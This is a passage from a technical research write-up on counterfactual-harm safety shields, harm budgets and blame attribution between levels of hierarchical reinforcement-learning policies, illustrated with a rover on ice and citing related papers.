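The methods differ where the default would fail. Model predictive shielding makes the agent follow the default until it reaches a recoverable state. A harm test also allows any action that does no more damage than the default, such as steering round an obstacle that the rover can no longer avoid by braking. It therefore always permits at least one action. At 4B in the windy grid, the ordinary shield with a 3% threshold permits no action. A harm test with the same threshold permits flying north, the default,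 and blocks hovering, which has a harm of 4.75%.

This freedom is dangerous if the damage measure is too coarse. Suppose the rover is 3 metres from an obstacle on the worst ice, where even full braking ends in a crash. If every crash counts as 1, no action can do worse than the default, so the shield would let the rover accelerate. Measuring severity fixes this. In the tractor-trailer task, Vaskov and colleagues multiplied the size of a collision by $1+v^2/2$, where $v$ is the speed. For the rover, this factor would be about 4.7 after full braking and 13.5 at the original 5 metres per second, so the two crashes would no longer count as equally harmful.

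Another failure arises if the two simulations do not share noise. Suppose the default crashes half the time, at a cost of 1, and the program compares each outcome with the default's average cost of 0.5. The default then exceeds its own average by 0.5 whenever it crashes, so its harm compared with itself comes out as

$$0.5\times(1-0.5)=0.25.$$

For a default that crashes with probability $q$, this false charge is $q(1-q)$. For braking in the example above, it is 0.16, so a shield with a threshold of 0.1 would reject its own fallback. At this threshold, the same happens for any $q$ between about 11% and 89%.

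Vaskov and colleagues' formula averages the default's outcome before subtracting it. This causes no error in their experiments, because their simulator supplies the exact noise and there is nothing to average. They also mention a proposal from psychology to reuse the observed noise with some probability and redraw it otherwise. If a program reused the noise in 80% of pairs, the false charge in the 50% example would fall from 0.25 to 0.05.

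Averaging damage before comparing outcomes can also hide harm. Suppose an action always causes damage of 0.5, while the default causes either 0 or 1 with equal probability. The action does no harm relative to the default's average damage, but compared case by case, it does harm of 0.5 half the time, or 0.25 on average. The shield should therefore subtract the default's damage from the action's within each pair, clip negative results to zero, and only then average, as Richens and colleagues do. With shared noise, the default's own harm is then exactly zero, so the shield can always allow the default.

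If the simulator cannot share noise, SAILR's rule is a better choice than exempting the default from the test. With the exemption, an action that differs only slightly from the default, such as braking at 99%, would still be assigned nearly all of the false harm, and the shield would block it. SAILR's rule uses average risks, which don't require shared noise. It still bounds total risk, but the shield can no longer distinguish causing a crash from failing to prevent one.

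### Small harms add up

Each harm test starts from the present state, so it doesn't count harm that earlier actions have already made unavoidable. Suppose a rover approaches an obstacle on the worst ice at 5 metres per second, and its shield makes 100 decisions per second, or one every 5 centimetres. Once the rover is about 4.2 metres away, it can no longer stop in time, and every further decision to keep going raises the speed of the eventual impact. But no single decision raises it by more than about 0.54 metres per second, so a shield with a threshold of 0.6 metres per second would accept them all, and the rover would hit the obstacle at full speed.

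With two decisions per second, the rover would travel 2.5 metres between decisions, and one decision could raise the impact speed by up to 3.8 metres per second, so the shield would intervene. The same threshold is therefore much weaker when the shield checks more often.

Comparing the whole trip with full braking from the depot onwards would avoid this problem. But with full braking the rover would never leave the depot, so every crash on the road would count as harm.

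A budget is a better repair. For a given sequence of noise, let $D_k$ be the damage if the agent follows its shielded policy for $k$ steps and the default afterwards. $D_0$ is the damage under the default alone, and $D_T$ is the damage after a full trip of $T$ steps. Then

$$\big[D_T-D_0\big]_+\;\le\;\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\big[D_{k+1}-D_k\big]_+.$$

The average of each term on the right is the harm that the shield calculates at that step. Suppose the shield subtracts the harm of every accepted action from a budget $B$, and allows only the default when the remainder is too small. The expected harm of the whole trip is then at most $B$, and the expected damage is at most the default's plus $B$. If the trip starts where the default is always safe and a crash counts as 1, the probability of a crash is at most $B$. The proof requires correct harm estimates that cover the rest of the trip, so a shield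 that replays only a few steps also needs a reliable estimate of later damage.

This budget is cautious. At the fork with two random junctions, turning left is safe and turning right always causes a crash, so the harm of turning right is 1 at either junction. A budget of 0.5 therefore blocks both right turns, although a policy that turns right at only one junction would meet the limit. The optimistic shield of Heck and colleagues permits both right turns, so it allows a policy that exceeds the limit.

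If turning left is the default, harm and violation are the same at the fork, so the proof by Heck and colleagues applies directly and shows that no shield can both keep total harm within 0.5 for every policy and leave unchanged every policy that already meets this limit.

The agent can still use more of its budget if it divides it in advance between the possible next states. With a budget of $y$, an action $a$ and new budgets $v(s')$ must satisfy

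$$h(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\le y,\qquad v(s')\ge0.$$

At the fork, the rover could assign a harm budget of 1 to junction 1 and 0 to junction 2. A state's share can be zero because the default never causes harm compared with itself. This makes a harm budget simpler to divide than a risk budget, where each state's share must cover the smallest risk still achievable from that state.

A designer could also try to choose the threshold from test data. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) does this for software that narrows down the answers a human expert may choose from, much like a pre-shield. Harm occurs when the expert is wrong with the software but would have been right without it. The user sets a limit on harm, and a statistical method called conformal risk control finds the settings that meet it. This works directly if harm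 can only fall as the setting increases, which holds under a causal assumption called counterfactual monotonicity. Under a weaker assumption, the method controls only an upper bound on harm, so it may reject acceptable settings.

The assumption is harder to defend for a rover. A stricter shield may stop it early and leave it in the path of a sliding van, so a lower threshold does not always mean less harm over a whole trip. The designer would have to test complete trips at each threshold instead of relying on results for single decisions.

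### A poor default permits poor actions

A harm test limits damage only relative to the default. If the default is braking, which crashes with probability 0.2, a harm threshold of 0.1 can admit an action that crashes with probability 0.3, as long as it crashes in every case where braking would and in one in eight of the others. The shield would allow this action even if steering onto the verge had a crash risk of only 0.05.

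One repair is to apply an ordinary risk test first. If any actions meet the risk threshold, the shield permits only those. Otherwise, it applies the harm test. In the example, the rover would have to steer onto the verge. Each decision then stays within the ordinary risk limit whenever an action can meet it, and the agent otherwise stays close to the default. The shield still needs a budget for the total risk over a trip.

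The designer can also make a shield both safer and less restrictive by improving its default policy. Wagener and colleagues show how to combine several default policies by taking the lowest risk estimate for each action across the policies, then choosing the action whose estimate is lowest. Their safety bound still holds for the combined policy. They also prove that, among the safest shields with a threshold of zero, the one based on the safest possible policy leaves the learner the most room to explore.

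The combined default has to choose between braking and swerving before the noise is known. Suppose the program instead compares each action with whichever of the two would have turned out better. If braking and swerving each crash 20% of the time, independently, braking has a harm of 0.16, because swerving would have prevented 80% of its crashes. Swerving has the same harm, so with a threshold of 0.1 the shield has no action left to allow.

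In this design, the default policy is both the standard for measuring harm and the fallback when the shield rejects an action, but different policies could fill these two roles. Banerjee and colleagues use a planner to find a recovery plan that earns more reward than full braking, while still using braking to determine which states count as recoverable. A harm-based shield could likewise measure harm relative to braking and let a planner choose the replacement, as long as the replacement passes the harm test. If no plan passes, the shield can still brake, so it keeps its guarantee.

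### Charging the learner for averted harm

When a post-shield replaces an action, the learner may not find out how bad its proposal was. Banerjee and colleagues record the rejected proposal with a large fixed penalty, and separately record what happened after the executed action. A shield that calculates harm could instead charge the learner for the harm it averted:

$$r'=r(s,\mu)-w\,h(s,a),$$

where $a$ is the rejected proposal, $r(s,\mu)$ is the reward from the default's action, and $w$ is a positive weight.

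Suppose the rover is again 3 metres from the obstacle on the worst ice, and the shield decides every half second. Full braking leads to an impact at 2.7 metres per second. Braking at 90% for half a second before braking fully raises the impact speed by about 0.2 metres per second, while coasting for that half second raises it by about 2.0. If the shield rejects both proposals, the penalty for coasting is nearly nine times the penalty for 90% braking. A fixed penalty would be the same for both. A penalty for the distance between the proposed and executed actions would also distinguish them, but it depends on how different the actions are, not on how much damage the difference would do.

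The penalty has to apply to the proposed action, not the executed one, or the learner would learn to avoid braking. In a simulator, the program can calculate the penalty afterwards by replaying the rejected proposal with the recorded noise. One replay per rejection is enough because training averages over many replays. The shield still needs many pairs or a critic to decide whether to reject an action. Li and colleagues similarly subtract a harm penalty from recorded outcomes before training, which leaves the learning algorithm unchanged.

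In theory, any positive weight on the penalty for rejected proposals is enough to stop the best policy from proposing actions that the shield rejects. A rejected proposal leads to the same next state and reward as proposing the default action directly, minus the penalty, so proposing the default is always better. An ordinary crash penalty has to exceed some threshold to have this effect. Wagener and colleagues prove a similar result for SAILR, where the learner experiences a rejected proposal as the end of the episode, with a penalty of 1. Their proof assumes that there is always an action the shield accepts. Without one, a learner might collect rewards first and incur the penalty later.

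An imperfect learner is harder to handle. The penalty for a proposal just above the harm threshold is only slightly more than $w\eta$, so a nearly optimal policy may still make many such proposals. They do no damage while the shield is on, but they matter if the designer wants to remove it after training. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a fixed penalty of 1, Wagener and colleagues prove that if a policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best in training, its discounted risk without the shield exceeds the default's by at most $\eta/(1-\gamma)+\varepsilon$. There is no such proof for a penalty based only on averted harm. The designer could end the episode at each rejection, as SAILR does, and impose a fixed penalty of 1 plus an amount that depends on the averted harm. That would probably preserve the bound while still penalizing worse mistakes more.

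## How could a harm constraint be built into a hierarchy?

A shield with a harm test checks one action at a time, so it can't keep a rover from turning onto an icy shortcut. The high-level policy makes that choice, so a designer could apply a harm constraint to that policy too. Vaskov and colleagues note that hierarchical methods are related to shielding because a high-level policy learns when to run the safe policy. They also note that a designer can train both levels with constraints.

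Their remark suggests two designs. One trains the high-level switch under a harm constraint, with the default policy among its options. The other gives each level its own default policy. Like the shield designs, both are untested, and the numbers in the examples are calculated rather than measured.

### A switch with a harm limit

Suppose the high-level policy chooses between a fast option and cautious driving, which is the default policy. Let $D_i$ be the damage over the whole trip if the hierarchy runs its first $i$ options and the default then drives the rest, always with the same noise. The harm of option $i$ is

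$$H_i=\big[D_i-D_{i-1}\big]_+,$$

and the high-level policy solves

$$\max\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i\gamma^{t_i}R_i\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i H_i\Big]\le d,$$

where $t_i$ is the step at which option $i$ starts and $R_i$ is the reward it collects. Choosing the default adds no harm, so some policy always meets the limit. As with a shield's harm budget, the expected damage of a trip is at most the default's plus $d$.

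Suppose that on one trip in ten the ice is so bad that both options crash half the time, and whenever one crashes, the other would have too. On the other nine, the fast option crashes 1% of the time and the cautious default never does. A rover that always takes the default crashes on 5% of trips, so no policy can meet a crash limit of 2%. Under that limit, the penalty weight keeps rising until the switch avoids the fast option wherever it adds any risk. Under a harm limit of 1%, the switch can always choose the fast option, because it causes a crash that the default would have avoided on only 0.9% of trips. The rover then saves time but crashes on 5.9% of trips instead of 5%.

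Training requires replaying the default once from the start of each option. The replay that gives $D_i$ is used for both option $i$ and the next option, so a 500-step trip with 20-step options needs 25 replays. Vaskov and colleagues' method would replay the default from each of the 500 states.

The ITES method of Gorbov and colleagues has most of the other parts. Its high-level cost critic learns from the total cost between one subgoal and the next. A designer could replace that cost with the harm over the same interval and leave the rest of the method unchanged.

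### Options of different lengths

The harm critic for options should not discount later harm. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a crash would count for 95% of its harm after a 5-step option but only 67% after a 40-step option. The high-level policy could then reduce its measured harm by putting a slow option before a dangerous one. Without a discount, the critic's target is

$$Q_H(s,z)=\mathbb{E}\big[H+Q_H(s',z')\big],$$

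where $H$ is the harm of option $z$, $s'$ is the state where it stops and $z'$ is the next option.

A separate harm limit on each option would favour short options. If each option may cause 1% harm, a 500-step trip may cause up to 25% harm with 20-step options and up to 100% with 5-step options. Limiting the total harm over the trip avoids this.

Measuring harm over a whole option also lets the rover finish a manoeuvre. Suppose an option first accelerates towards a parked cart and then steers round it. After the acceleration, the default of braking could no longer prevent a crash, so a step-by-step measure would assign that step a harm of 1. The harm over the whole option is zero because the rover gets past safely. That value is correct only if the option runs to the end. If a shield interrupts it halfway, the program should end the option there and measure the harm from that point.

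### A default for each level

Full braking is a sensible default for a controller. For a policy that picks routes, it has the same weakness as staying in the depot, because every later crash would count as harm. A better default subgoal $\bar z$ for that policy is the next junction on the main road.

The default controller $\mu$ chooses a default action in each state. For example, it could drive slowly towards any subgoal and brake if something blocks the way. Its actions have to depend on the subgoal, because a controller that always stopped would make every subgoal look equally safe.

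Let $D(z,\pi)$ be the damage when the high-level policy picks subgoal $z$ and the learned controller $\pi$ carries it out. The simplest measure replaces one level at a time with its default, using the same noise:

$$H_{\text{high}}=\mathbb{E}\big[[D(z,\pi)-D(\bar z,\pi)]_+\big],\qquad H_{\text{low}}=\mathbb{E}\big[[D(z,\pi)-D(z,\mu)]_+\big].$$

Each level has its own limit and penalty weight. Both limits can always be met together, because a level that follows its default counts as causing no harm. Suppose the high-level policy sends the rover across a frozen pond, where the ice would break at any speed. The controller receives no penalty, because its default of driving slowly would not have helped. The high-level policy receives the whole penalty, provided its default route, the main road, was safe.

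### Which level caused the crash?

This measure can give the wrong total when both levels contribute to a crash. Suppose the high-level policy chooses the icy shortcut and the learned controller takes the shortcut's bend too fast. The rover would have been safe at that speed on the main road, or at low speed on the shortcut. In the table, 1 means a crash.

| Crash needs both | Learned controller | Default controller |
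|---|---|---|
| Risky subgoal | 1 | 0 |
| Default subgoal | 0 | 0 |

Replacing either level prevents the crash, so the program charges each level a harm of 1. The total is 2 for a single crash.

Now suppose the subgoal lies across the frozen pond, and the learned controller drives so fast that it would also have crashed on the main road.

| Either is enough | Learned controller | Default controller |
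|---|---|---|
| Risky subgoal | 1 | 1 |
| Default subgoal | 1 | 0 |

Replacing either level alone with its default would not prevent the crash, so the program attributes no harm to either level. Both levels stay within their harm limits, even though using both defaults would have prevented the crash.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result, avoids both errors. It starts with both defaults, adds the learned levels one at a time and records how much damage each adds. It then averages over the two possible orders:

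$$\phi_{\text{high}}=\tfrac12\big[D(z,\mu)-D(\bar z,\mu)\big]+\tfrac12\big[D(z,\pi)-D(\bar z,\pi)\big],$$

$$\phi_{\text{low}}=\tfrac12\big[D(\bar z,\pi)-D(\bar z,\mu)\big]+\tfrac12\big[D(z,\pi)-D(z,\mu)\big].$$

The rule assigns the full charge to the level it adds last if the crash needs both levels, and to the level it adds first if either alone is enough. Averaging over the two orders gives each level one half in both cases, and the shares always add up to $D(z,\pi)-D(\bar z,\mu)$.

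A share of the blame can also be negative. If the learned controller gets the rover safely through a risky route where the default controller would have crashed, the formula gives the high level a share of $\tfrac12$ and the controller $-\tfrac12$, even though there was no crash. To assign blame only for harm, the program should divide it only after a crash that the two defaults together would have avoided. For each such crash, either the two levels split the blame equally or one level gets all of it.

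### What research on blame has proved

*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) studies the same problem for separate agents that work together. It assigns each agent a share of the blame for the gap between the group's return and the best return the group could have earned. It proves that the Shapley value is the only rule with three properties: the blame adds up to the whole gap, agents that contribute equally receive equal blame, and an agent's blame depends only on what it adds to each possible group and never falls when those contributions grow.

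In one simulation, four agents gain a point at each step if at least $m$ of them choose the lower path, and lose a point otherwise. All four always choose the upper path. If one agent on the lower path would be enough ($m=1$), replacing one agent at a time assigns each agent blame for the whole loss, so the blame adds up to four times the actual loss. If two are needed ($m=2$), the same method assigns no blame, because replacing one agent doesn't change the outcome. Shapley values always add up to the actual loss.

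But the Shapley value can reward the wrong behaviour. In another simulation, one agent steers through a grid and a second can overrule it but incurs a penalty for doing so, much like a high-level policy that takes over from a controller. The second agent relies on a model of how the first behaves. It performs best when this model is correct and should then receive the least blame, but the Shapley value assigns it less blame under some incorrect models.

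Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no rule can have all four of these properties:

- The blame adds up to the total loss.
- Agents that contribute equally receive equal blame.
- An agent that contributes nothing receives no blame.
- An agent never receives more blame for changing to a policy with an equal or better joint result.

The frozen pond example shows why. If the high-level policy switches to the default subgoal, the rover still crashes, but only the controller is now at fault, so the high level must receive no blame. Because the switch didn't change the outcome, the last property requires that the high level also received no blame before the switch. The same argument applies to the controller, so neither level is blamed for an avoidable crash.

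They propose a compromise called average participation. It takes the improvement that each group of agents could achieve, divides it equally among the members whose choices can matter, and then averages over all groups. It never assigns more than the total and satisfies a weaker form of the last property. For the rover, with the best available choices as the defaults, the rules give the following shares.

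| Rule | Crash needs both: each level | Total | Either is enough: each level | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace one level at a time | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Average participation | 1/2 | 1 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

A crash may also be partly unavoidable. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) describes two cars approaching a junction in snow. If they brake, one fails to stop with probability 0.2 and the other with probability 0.6. Neither brakes, and they crash. Had both braked, they would still have crashed with probability 0.12, so the method divides only the remaining 0.88 between them. The car with the better brakes adds $0.6-0.12=0.48$ to the risk if the other car brakes and $1-0.2=0.8$ if it does not, so its share is the average, 0.64. The other car's share is 0.24. Like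 counterfactual harm, this method leaves out unavoidable damage, but it compares the cars' behaviour with the safest possible behaviour instead of a fixed default.

*MACIE* (2025) uses a baseline policy for the agents outside each group, which is the same construction as replacing a level with its default. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) measures risk against a safe baseline and divides it among individual actions. A designer could use this approach to find which subgoal on a route caused the damage. Two levels have only four possible combinations, but 25 subgoals have about 34 million, so the program would have to sample them.

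The 2021 work by Triantafyllou and colleagues concerns average performance, but harm concerns particular events. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) deals with such events. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) goes further and traces how one action affected an outcome. In a simulated case of sepsis, a clinician followed an AI system's advice and the treatment failed. If the clinician had overridden the advice at step 10, the treatment would have had an 82% chance of succeeding. The method attributes about 46% of this effect to how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards, and the rest to the change in the patient's condition.

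They also tested the method on a language model that gave instructions to two learned controllers in a grid world, a setup close to a two-level hierarchy. A similar analysis could show how much of a subgoal's harm came through the controller's response to it. With recorded data, the method also needs an assumption about how noise affects outcomes.

### Two levels of one system

Fairness matters less when both levels belong to one system, because penalizing each level in full for the same crash is unfair to no one, although it doubles the penalty. The designer also knows both policies exactly, whereas Triantafyllou and colleagues had to consider agents whose policies are uncertain. With such agents, a rule that relies on a single estimate often assigns too much blame.

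The penalties used in training should make the whole system safer. Suppose the high-level policy can choose between two subgoals, and the default subgoal is always safe.

| Subgoal | Crash rate, learned controller | Crash rate, default controller | High level's Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 10%, in the same conditions | 0.10 |
| B | 15% | 0% | 0.075 |

The high level receives a smaller penalty for B, even though the rover crashes more often on the way there, because half the blame goes to the controller. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) proposes Shapley-style shares as training signals for systems of several language models. A designer who used them in a hierarchy would need to watch for this effect.

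A single limit on joint harm avoids the problem:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[[D(z,\pi)-D(\bar z,\mu)]_+\big]\le d.$$

Both levels then receive the same penalty, 0.10 for A and 0.15 for B. In the frozen pond example, neither level can reduce the joint harm penalty by changing alone, so training may stall. Shapley shares would help there, because if the high level switched to the main road, its share would fall from one half to zero and the controller would receive the full penalty.

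The joint limit is probably the better constraint because it measures the damage the system adds. To prevent stalling, the program can sometimes switch both levels to their defaults at once during training. The designer can still calculate Shapley shares afterwards to decide which level to retrain.

Vaskov and colleagues expect that comparing several policies may require elements of Beckers and colleagues' definition, in which all the alternatives are considered together. Comparing the system with both defaults at once is a small step toward this.

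### An experiment

The rover task of Vaskov and colleagues would be a good starting point, because its simulator supplies the exact noise. The corridor would need a junction between an icy shortcut and a longer main road, so that the high-level policy has a real choice. The experiment should compare:

- a learner without a hierarchy, under an ordinary crash limit;
- a learner without a hierarchy, under the plain harm constraint;
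- a hierarchy under an ordinary crash limit;
- a hierarchy with a harm-constrained switch;
- a hierarchy with a default for each level, in three versions that replace one level at a time, use Shapley shares or limit joint harm.

The ordinary limits show whether an improvement comes from the harm constraint or the hierarchy, because a hierarchy can raise success rates without a harm constraint, as it did in the mazes of Gorbov and colleagues.

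The designs measure harm against different defaults, so the tests should compare every finished policy with the same default, such as slow driving on the main road. They should also report crash rates, impact speeds and travel times, because a policy can cause little harm and still crash often. In about half the starts, the default should be unable to avoid a crash, as in the original rover task. If every start were safe, an ordinary limit might work as well as a harm constraint.

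Some trips should include a crash that both levels must contribute to, and others a crash that either level could cause alone. If the reasoning about blame is right, replacing one level at a time will often leave the second kind uncorrected. The researchers should also repeat the training with options of 5, 20 and 40 steps under the same total limit, to check that harm stays about the same.

Each method should have the same number of simulated steps, including replays. Each should also have at least ten training runs, because results may vary more in a hierarchy, where each level has to adapt while the other is still changing.
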